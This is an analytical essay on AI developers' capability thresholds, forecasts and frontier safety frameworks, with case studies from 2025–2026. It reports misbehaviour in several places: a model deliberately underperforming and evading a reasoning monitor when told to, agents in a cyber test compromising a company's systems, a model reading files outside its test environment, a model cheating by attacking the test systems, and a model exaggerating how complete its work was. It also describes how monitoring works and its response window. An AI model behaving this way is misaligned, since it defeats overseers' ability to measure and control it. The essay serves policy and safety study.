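If the formula gives a trigger that existing models have already passed, the developer is late and should start work immediately. The estimate of the dangerous level may also be wrong. If that level is 32 hours instead of 64, every trigger in the table must be halved.

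### What the tests miss

Developers can't measure the shortfall *s* directly, because it depends partly on techniques nobody has tried yet. It can be large, as with the model whose score on a software test nearly doubled with better tools.

Testers cause some of the shortfall. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low.

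A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't find a testing method that overcomes this, it may instead use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may put much more effort than its own testers into getting dangerous help from a model, so it tests with extra tools and computing power. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up development, so it can use its own progress as evidence of what a model can do. That is reasonable, but this progress can still understate the model's abilities, since staff may take months to learn how to use a new model well.

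A developer can estimate *s* by retesting old models with current tools. If last year's model can now do tasks twice as long as its original tests suggested, the developer has a reason to use a factor of at least two for the next model.

### How likely the danger has to be

The calculation so far uses a single doubling time, but the developer will be unsure of it. Suppose the developer thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be above or below four months, and has a 5 percent chance of being below 2.5 months. If everything else in the example is right, a trigger at 16 hours leaves a 50 percent chance that the protections will be late in the worst case, and lowering the trigger to 7 hours reduces that chance to 5 percent.

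The right choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that models will become dangerous before the protections are ready, unless work starts now. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer prepares and the danger doesn't come in time. Let *M* be the extra cost of a missed danger, in which the danger comes and the developer hasn't prepared. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of waiting is *pM*. They are equal when

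*p*\* = *F*/(*F* + *M*)

and the developer should act if the probability is higher than this. If a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, *p*\* is 1/21, or about 5 percent. Waiting until the danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes cost the same.

A low bar for action also gives some protection against bad forecasts. Suppose a developer receives 100 forecasts over the years. Sixty put the danger at 2 percent, 25 at 10 percent, ten at 30 percent and five at 70 percent. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 20. The table gives the expected results of acting at 5 percent and at 50 percent when the forecasts are accurate, when the true odds are three times as high, and when they are a third as high:

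| True odds | Act at | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 5% | 31.0 | 1.2 | 55 |
| As forecast | 50% | 1.5 | 6.7 | 136 |
| Three times as high | 5% | 23.8 | 3.5 | 93 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 0.6 | 15.3 | 307 |
| A third as high | 5% | 35.7 | 0.4 | 44 |
| A third as high | 50% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 54 |

When forecasts are too low, acting at 50 percent does much worse, because the developer then waits until the true chance of danger is 75 percent. At a forecast of 5 percent, the true chance is only 14 percent. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave three of the four AI results a chance above 5 percent, but gave none a chance above 50 percent.

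Even with accurate forecasts, 31 of the 40 alarms are false when the developer acts at 5 percent. Staff may stop taking alarms seriously, or executives may weaken the rule after several unnecessary delays. If a false alarm costs four times as much as the developer assumed, *p*\* rises to 17 percent.

This is a good reason to use different probabilities for different actions. If missing a danger would do 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the developer should test once the probability of danger reaches 0.5 percent. An unnecessary delay to a release does more harm than an unnecessary test. If missing the danger would do only four times as much harm as the delay, delaying makes sense only above 20 percent.

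Developers don't publish figures like these, but some of their rules imply a low bar for treating a model as having crossed a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to do so unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets European and Californian rules, describes cases where OpenAI treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. But people can disagree about what "rule out" means. An evaluator who requires the chance to be below 1 percent will treat models as crossing the threshold much more often than one who accepts 10 percent.

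### Warnings and levels in current frameworks

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold may be based on test results and expert judgment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

That definition covers the time between tests but not the time needed to build protections. In the invented example, with a doubling time of 2.5 months, a margin covering only the two months between tests would put the trigger at 37 hours instead of 7. That would be enough only if the protections were already built. Google DeepMind applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, but says it may choose the specific measures only when a model gets there, because it can't always anticipate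 what will be appropriate.

Google DeepMind can also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense if the original test was too easy, but a developer under pressure to release a model could make the same argument.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, distinguishes them from alert thresholds. An alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a critical level, whereas a tracked level is a separate threshold for abilities that could cause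 "significant" but not "severe" harm. A model that reaches a tracked level needs a risk assessment and protections in proportion to that harm.

The tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ mainly in those two words, and the commentary's objection is that the framework doesn't explain the difference in practice. Nadia and Paul could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree on which level it has reached. Numbers would help, and OpenAI's 2025 framework gives figures for severe harm. Its 2026 document also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

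Google DeepMind's other tracked level applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. According to the commentary, this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but it is notably vague about which tests would determine whether it applies.

OpenAI's High level for AI research serves partly as an early warning. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by then, because those investments have to be in place at the Critical level. The distance between the two levels is a safety margin, but OpenAI doesn't give the speed of progress or the lead time, and without them nobody can know whether the margin is wide enough. That uncertainty helps explain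 why OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate protections.

Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and keeps a sixfold margin below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If a model narrowly passes one test, effective compute can be four times as high by the next, which leaves room for only another 1.5-fold increase. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, effective compute would grow that much in about six weeks, so a developer that needed six months to build protections would finish them far too late.

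Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about buffers. It replaced the number with informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full assessment. At the same time, it extended the maximum interval between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. If the doubling time is 2.5 months, the three extra months add more than one doubling to the margin in the formula. Better tests might make up for this, but only if they reduce the shortfall by more than half.

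### The dates that European rules ask for

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each risk with tiers, developers that sign it must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, combined forecasts or estimates made with other developers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

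A forecast that gives a probability distribution is much more useful than one that gives a single date. Suppose a developer needs eight months to prepare for the next tier, and gives a 10 percent chance of reaching it within six months and a 50 percent chance within fourteen. The chance of reaching it before preparations are finished is then at least 10 percent. If the developer's threshold for starting to prepare is a 5 percent chance, it should already have started. Someone who saw only the fourteen-month figure might miss this, because it seems to leave six months to spare.

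The estimates can also affect what a developer is allowed to do. If it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, the Code (Samwald et al.) requires it to take appropriate measures before it continues. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model's capabilities, incomplete testing, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the possibility that protections fail. It gives no formula for combining these factors and sets no size for the margin.

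The requirement to consider past accuracy gives developers a reason to keep and score their old forecasts, but the passage on dates doesn't require them to publish the estimates or report how earlier ones turned out. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, so its staff can compare successive estimates even if the public can't. The chairs of the drafting groups doubted that the office had enough staff for this. In their 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and consider what they meant for the office, and called for a dedicated foresight unit.

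### Thresholds for risk instead of ability

A developer could instead set a threshold for risk, for example by promising to act if a model would add more than 1 percent to the annual chance of a deadly epidemic. The main argument for this is that people care about risk, and ability is only part of it. A model that gives expert advice on viruses is more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only a hundred vetted laboratories can. It is also less dangerous if sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. An ability threshold stays the same in all these situations unless the developer rewrites it. With a risk threshold, the developer must also say how much danger it considers acceptable, and it becomes possible to compare biological attacks with cyberattacks.

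One objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate risk well enough to use it as a trigger. In Righetti's model, the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a very small group with AI help had a 90 percent range from 0.15 to 13 percent. A developer that had promised to act at 1 percent could choose an estimate from that range to justify almost any decision, and has a financial interest in choosing a low one. Ability tests are imperfect too, but an outsider can check a test's result by repeating it, which isn't possible with an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

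Samwald and colleagues take a middle position. Under the Code, developers must define risk tiers in terms of measurable abilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

A developer can also use risk estimates to choose an ability threshold, then test whether a model has crossed it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster put the annual risk at 0.7 percent if a quarter of novices with models completed the core laboratory tasks, and at 1.3 percent if half did. A developer that accepted those figures and wanted to act at 1 percent risk could set its threshold at about 38 percent of novices. Someone who thought the true risk was a tenth as large would object that the risk would be only 0.13 percent even if half of novices succeeded. The two could still agree on whether a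 model had crossed the threshold while disagreeing about where to set it.

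## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that a model had reached, or might have reached, one of their thresholds. In most cases, they couldn't tell from their tests before release whether the model had reached the threshold, so they acted on the possibility that it had.

### Biology in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided after that release to put stronger protections on its next frontier model, even if tests hadn't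 shown a need for them. The company wanted the protections ready early and expected the first version to need fixing.

Claude Opus 4 followed in May. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. These results did not establish that it could significantly help a novice. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for the stronger protections, because it "could not rule out" that the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, didn't come close to the threshold and kept the older protections.

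Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material, at first only material about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that reliably gets past the protections. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the model's weights, to prevent theft. The weights are so large that copying them out at this speed would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice.

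Anthropic prepared all this within about three months of releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Finding out whether Opus 4 needed it was harder. At launch, Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Sixteen months later, it still had no firm answer for much stronger models. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic judges that the model has this ability. A few pages later, it writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that, as a precaution, it has treated earlier models as having the ability.

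By its own later account, OpenAI described in June 2025 how it was preparing for models that reached High in biology. In July it similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software, as High without definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold. Respondents to AI Digest's survey around the start of the year had given this rating change a 30 percent chance.

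OpenAI was still calling the designation precautionary in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to get an upper bound on what the model can do:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
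|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four tests on its unadjusted scores and three with the adjustment. On the hands-on test, it refused about 16 of the 60 questions and got roughly 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 percent. This suggests that it would have passed if it had answered everything, unless the questions it refused were harder. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies with novices could still change its conclusion.

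In spring 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up mitigations. In August it reported a similar alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November, it judged that the model was still below the critical level for cyberattacks, so the cyberattack alert had given at least half a year's warning.

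### Cybersecurity reaches High

OpenAI's next warning, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), reported that its models' scores on hacking competitions had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. Based on this trend, OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

That was a sensible reading of the numbers, although two results from different models are weak evidence of a trend. On an S-shaped curve, the same rate of progress would bring the score to about 96 percent by February. The test was about to stop being useful, and OpenAI could either prepare for High immediately or wait for a result that might provide little information.

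CISO Marketplace (2026), a news site for security managers, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 23 January 2026 that the company would reach High "soon". In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The public had about two months' notice. By September, OpenAI had retired the hacking competitions because its models had saturated them. The competitions had given early evidence that models were nearing High, but they were no help in judging whether a model had reached Critical.

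### Astra, from the first finding to release

OpenAI took only a few days to decide that it could not rule out Astra being at Critical. It wrote on 7 August 2026 that it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent internal tests and experts' assessments.

The most familiar kind of test was of little use by then. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thought the model might have remembered some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI then wrote a new version using flaws that became public only after that data ended. On the new version, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model.

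OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and permission to search the web. They only supervised it for safety and checked the results. Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. It did the same for a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours.

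Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was at Critical, a level a model can reach in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". One could reasonably argue that a browser and an operating system aren't many, and that Irregular's results count against the designation. The second is to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a goal, which is closer to what the experts saw. OpenAI could have defended a rating of High, so in this case it chose the stricter reading of its own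 threshold.

Astra's development slowed because of both a security incident and the Critical threshold. The incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened shortly before the finding on Astra. OpenAI says it then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its training systems. The finding of 7 August led it to pause any other work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That seems fair, but the incident would probably have caused some delay even without a Critical threshold.

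OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

Monitoring was the most measurable cost. Earlier, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Automated detectors check each token that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. This takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a job that keeps 100 chips busy needs roughly another 20 to watch it. (The figure varies a lot between jobs, and it isn't a fifth of OpenAI's total computing.)

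OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm or pause the work, so a model could continue for about an hour. That is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to build an attack on an operating system, but it may be too long if the model already has a working attack.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding, and initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs checks beyond the model's own refusals. It concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

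Outsiders had little time to check that conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily Astra might evade monitoring, but it couldn't complete the tests on long tasks with tools, and it said limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

### Harm before any release

In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised the company's systems. Astra wasn't involved.

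Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, so by OpenAI's own classification the model in the incident was below that level. At High, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public products had at the time. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and believes they would have prevented the incident.

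Evaluators have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But running the model without safeguards can cause the harm they are testing for. A safety margin doesn't help if the developer can find out what a model can do only by running it unprotected. Since its capabilities aren't known until the test is over, tests need their own protections, chosen for what the model *might* be able to do.

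Anthropic has encountered the problem too. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment, though Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident. It gives a model extremely hard hacking tasks, on which the model could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but six days after its release OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

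### Automated research after the tests ran out

Developers found it much harder to judge whether models could automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was still the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company relied instead on its general impression of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could do so with the tools available then or soon afterwards.

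The survey was weaker evidence than that result suggests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that five of the 16 had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and afterwards described them as having had an easier or different threshold in mind, or as having become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic didn't follow up similarly with people who had given reassuring answers, which would tend to bias the result toward reassurance.

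The answer options were a bigger problem. The most reassuring one was that the model was "unlikely" to reach the threshold within three months, which meant a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent and one who thought it was 45 percent would tick the same box. A developer that wants to act once the chance passes 5 percent can't use the survey to decide whether to act, even if everyone answers honestly and accurately.

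METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It also objected that progress could speed up dramatically before research was fully automated, for instance if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for making such decisions had "broken down".

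If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are under control. Anthropic had promised to write a report meeting that standard for every leading model stronger than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on a subjective judgment of what the model could do. This partly protected it against misjudging whether a model had crossed the threshold. It is a sensible, low-effort precaution, but the approach works only for protections that take little enough work to apply without knowing whether they are needed.

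By September, Anthropic had stopped running the older research tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Its main evidence that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers was the judgment of staff who had used the model every day and didn't think it was close to doing so. They reported that it stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions.

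Anthropic had one new test, in which the model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. That threshold is Anthropic's own judgment, but later models can be measured against it.

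The threshold's other condition, that AI double the rate of progress, was even harder to check. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling, but it admitted that its measures lag and might miss a very recent change. It has also removed many of those measures from its public report. It was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk was low, because the tests had saturated and it saw early signs that progress might be speeding up.

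OpenAI relied more on scores when it judged that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. In one of its tests, a model has to fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. Astra fixed 32 of them (78 percent), which was below the indicative threshold. Only nine bugs remain, so this test may soon be saturated like the others.

All of these findings assume that the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it underperforms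 without being told to. But a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who has to prove what

If a developer has to act only when a model is proven dangerous, weak tests favour release. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, which Anthropic's 2025 policy used, weak tests favour protection instead, because the developer must protect the model unless it can show that the model is safe.

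Suppose a developer thinks that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and considers the danger ruled out if the chance falls below 5 percent. It has a test that 95 percent of dangerous models pass. The value of the test depends on how many harmless models pass it too:

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
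| 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

A fail rules out the danger in the first row, but neither a pass nor a fail does in the second. As general ability rises, harmless models pass more of these tests, so almost every new model is classed as "cannot rule out", even if none of them is dangerous. The developer must then either apply safeguards to all of them or find better evidence.

Anthropic applied protections against biological weapons but looked for other evidence about automated research. This may be because it had better evidence about research, since its staff can watch a model try to do their own jobs but nobody can watch novices try to build a weapon. A less flattering explanation is that the biological protections were ready, while those for the next research level would have been more burdensome. Both explanations may be true. Outsiders could tell them apart more easily if Anthropic stated in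 advance what probability counts as ruling something out.

"Cannot rule out" also doesn't indicate how likely the developer thinks it is that the model has reached the threshold. It could mean a 6 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, which call for different responses. OpenAI replaced its "cannot rule out" statement for Astra with a firm finding 25 days later, while Anthropic never replaced its statement for Opus 4 with one.

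A developer can restrict a model even after concluding that it is below a threshold. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher of its two biological thresholds because it concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but it still restricted the model's help with some biological research. Caution has drawbacks, since Anthropic's classifiers block some harmless requests and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending against cyberattacks.

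### How much warning the thresholds gave

The table covers the four occasions when Anthropic or OpenAI first applied a higher level of protection. The notice period starts with the developer's public warning, except for Astra, where it is the few days of testing before the finding.

| Case | Notice | Main protections ready at the finding? | Did the developer later confirm that this model had crossed? |
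|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons, May 2025 | About 3 months | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | About 1 month | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | About 2 months | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, August 2026 | A few days | No | Yes |

The first three cases and Google DeepMind's cyber alert support the view that thresholds give useful warning. In each, the developer saw the capability coming and acted before being sure of it. Three other cases count against this view. OpenAI had to stop work on Astra because its controls weren't ready, Anthropic's research tests saturated without showing how close Opus 4.6 was to the threshold, and the Hugging Face incident happened before any threshold had led to adequate controls on testing.

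The count is four against three, but it depends on the purpose of the warning. If the purpose is to have protections in place before the public can use a model, Astra moves to the other side and the count becomes five against two. If the purpose is to be ready before a dangerous model exists inside the company, the favourable cases are weaker than they look, because notice of a public release is little guide to how long the developer had already been running the model.

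The favourable cases are also easier tests. In three of the four, nobody has established that the model was dangerous, so it is unclear whether the protections were introduced in time or long before anyone needed them. In the only case where the developer confirmed that its model had crossed the threshold, the developer had a few days' notice.

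## Committing in advance to a response

A developer that promises a response in advance decides under less pressure than one that waits until a model becomes dangerous. By then, the company will have spent heavily on training, customers will be waiting, and a rival may be about to release a similar model.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, and so announces that it won't build dams to protect them. People expect the government to give in once the houses are there, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams. If the government could bind itself not to build dams, nobody would build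 the houses.

Something similar can happen inside an AI company. If staff expect executives to waive a threshold, they have less reason to finish the protections on time. Then, when a model reaches the threshold, the protections aren't ready, stopping would be expensive, and a waiver looks sensible. If staff believe the company's promise to stop, they finish the protections earlier, and the company may never have to stop.

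### A rule written for the wrong future

Suppose a developer under little pressure decides that missing a danger would be four times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. By the cost-ratio rule, it should delay if the chance of danger is above 20 percent. A year later, with a rival close behind, executives feel that a delay would be three times as bad as they had thought, which raises the threshold to 43 percent. If they have learned something new about the harm from delay, the higher threshold may be right. If they already knew that a rival would be close behind, the change is time inconsistency, and a rule made a year earlier would have prevented it.

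The rule might be to delay any model that passes a certain test. Whether this is a good rule depends on whether the test still means what the developer thought it would. The table gives the expected cost of each choice after a pass, where 1 is the cost of an unnecessary delay:

| | Chance of danger | Cost of delaying | Cost of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test still works | 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 |
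| The test has become too easy | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Executives with a bar of 43 percent will release the model whether or not the test still works, which is a mistake if it does, while a developer bound by the rule will delay in both cases, which is a mistake if the test no longer works. On these figures, the rule does better than the executives only if the test has more than a 60 percent chance of still working. A developer that can't predict how its tests will hold up may do better without the rule, even if it knows its executives will be biased.

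A third possibility is a rule that the developer can break by accepting a penalty. Susanne Lohmann (1992) studied this kind of rule for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. In her model, a government can overrule the central banker but is penalized for doing so. In the example above, a penalty between 0.9 and 2.65 would make the executives delay when the test works and break the rule when it doesn't. With a smaller penalty they would always release, and with a larger one they would always delay. For a voluntary safety framework, the penalty is mostly embarrassment, and nobody can set its size with much precision.

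### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the protections weren't ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

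Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that the company would pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every leading developer. If it paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and less careful companies would lead.

Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps some of its old commitments whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The more demanding ones are now only recommendations for the whole industry. These include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument" that a model automating AI research won't make catastrophe significantly more likely.

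Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were lax. According to Williams and Freund, it now begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try to match any competitor's protections that are more effective and cost about the same.

To make up for the lost commitments, Anthropic added two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable." Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

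Later versions have mostly changed the oversight. On 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still separates the recommendations, the roadmap and the reports.

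### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision. He had pushed for it for about a year. He bases his argument partly on competition, but mostly on what Anthropic learned from trying to follow the old rules.

He had once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to stop before imposing serious risk, but late enough to persuade governments to act. No such threshold appeared in biology. Nine months after switching on ASL-3 as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

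The premise fits biology better than hacking. With Astra, OpenAI went from suspicion to a firm finding within a month, though that was six months after Karnofsky wrote. A company can also commit in advance when the line is blurred, because a "cannot rule out" standard like the one behind ASL-3 doesn't need a clear line. Anthropic met that commitment, and the burden was manageable.

Karnofsky thinks a pause is different because a company may spend years unable to show either that risk is low or that it is high. If it paused alone during that time, he argues, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a company has more influence in calling for a general slowdown if it is in the lead.

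Williams and Freund think a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would attract much less attention. But they think Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused, so they consider the loss smaller than it looks.

Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's three-week hold on its largest planned training run, after the first finding on Astra, is some evidence against this, but Karnofsky was worried about security requirements that might take years to meet.

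Karnofsky's third premise is that attaching severe consequences to a threshold distorts the assessment of risk. If declaring that a model had crossed the threshold meant stopping work, everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't, or that the protections were nearly good enough. He says he felt this pressure, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with such pressure.

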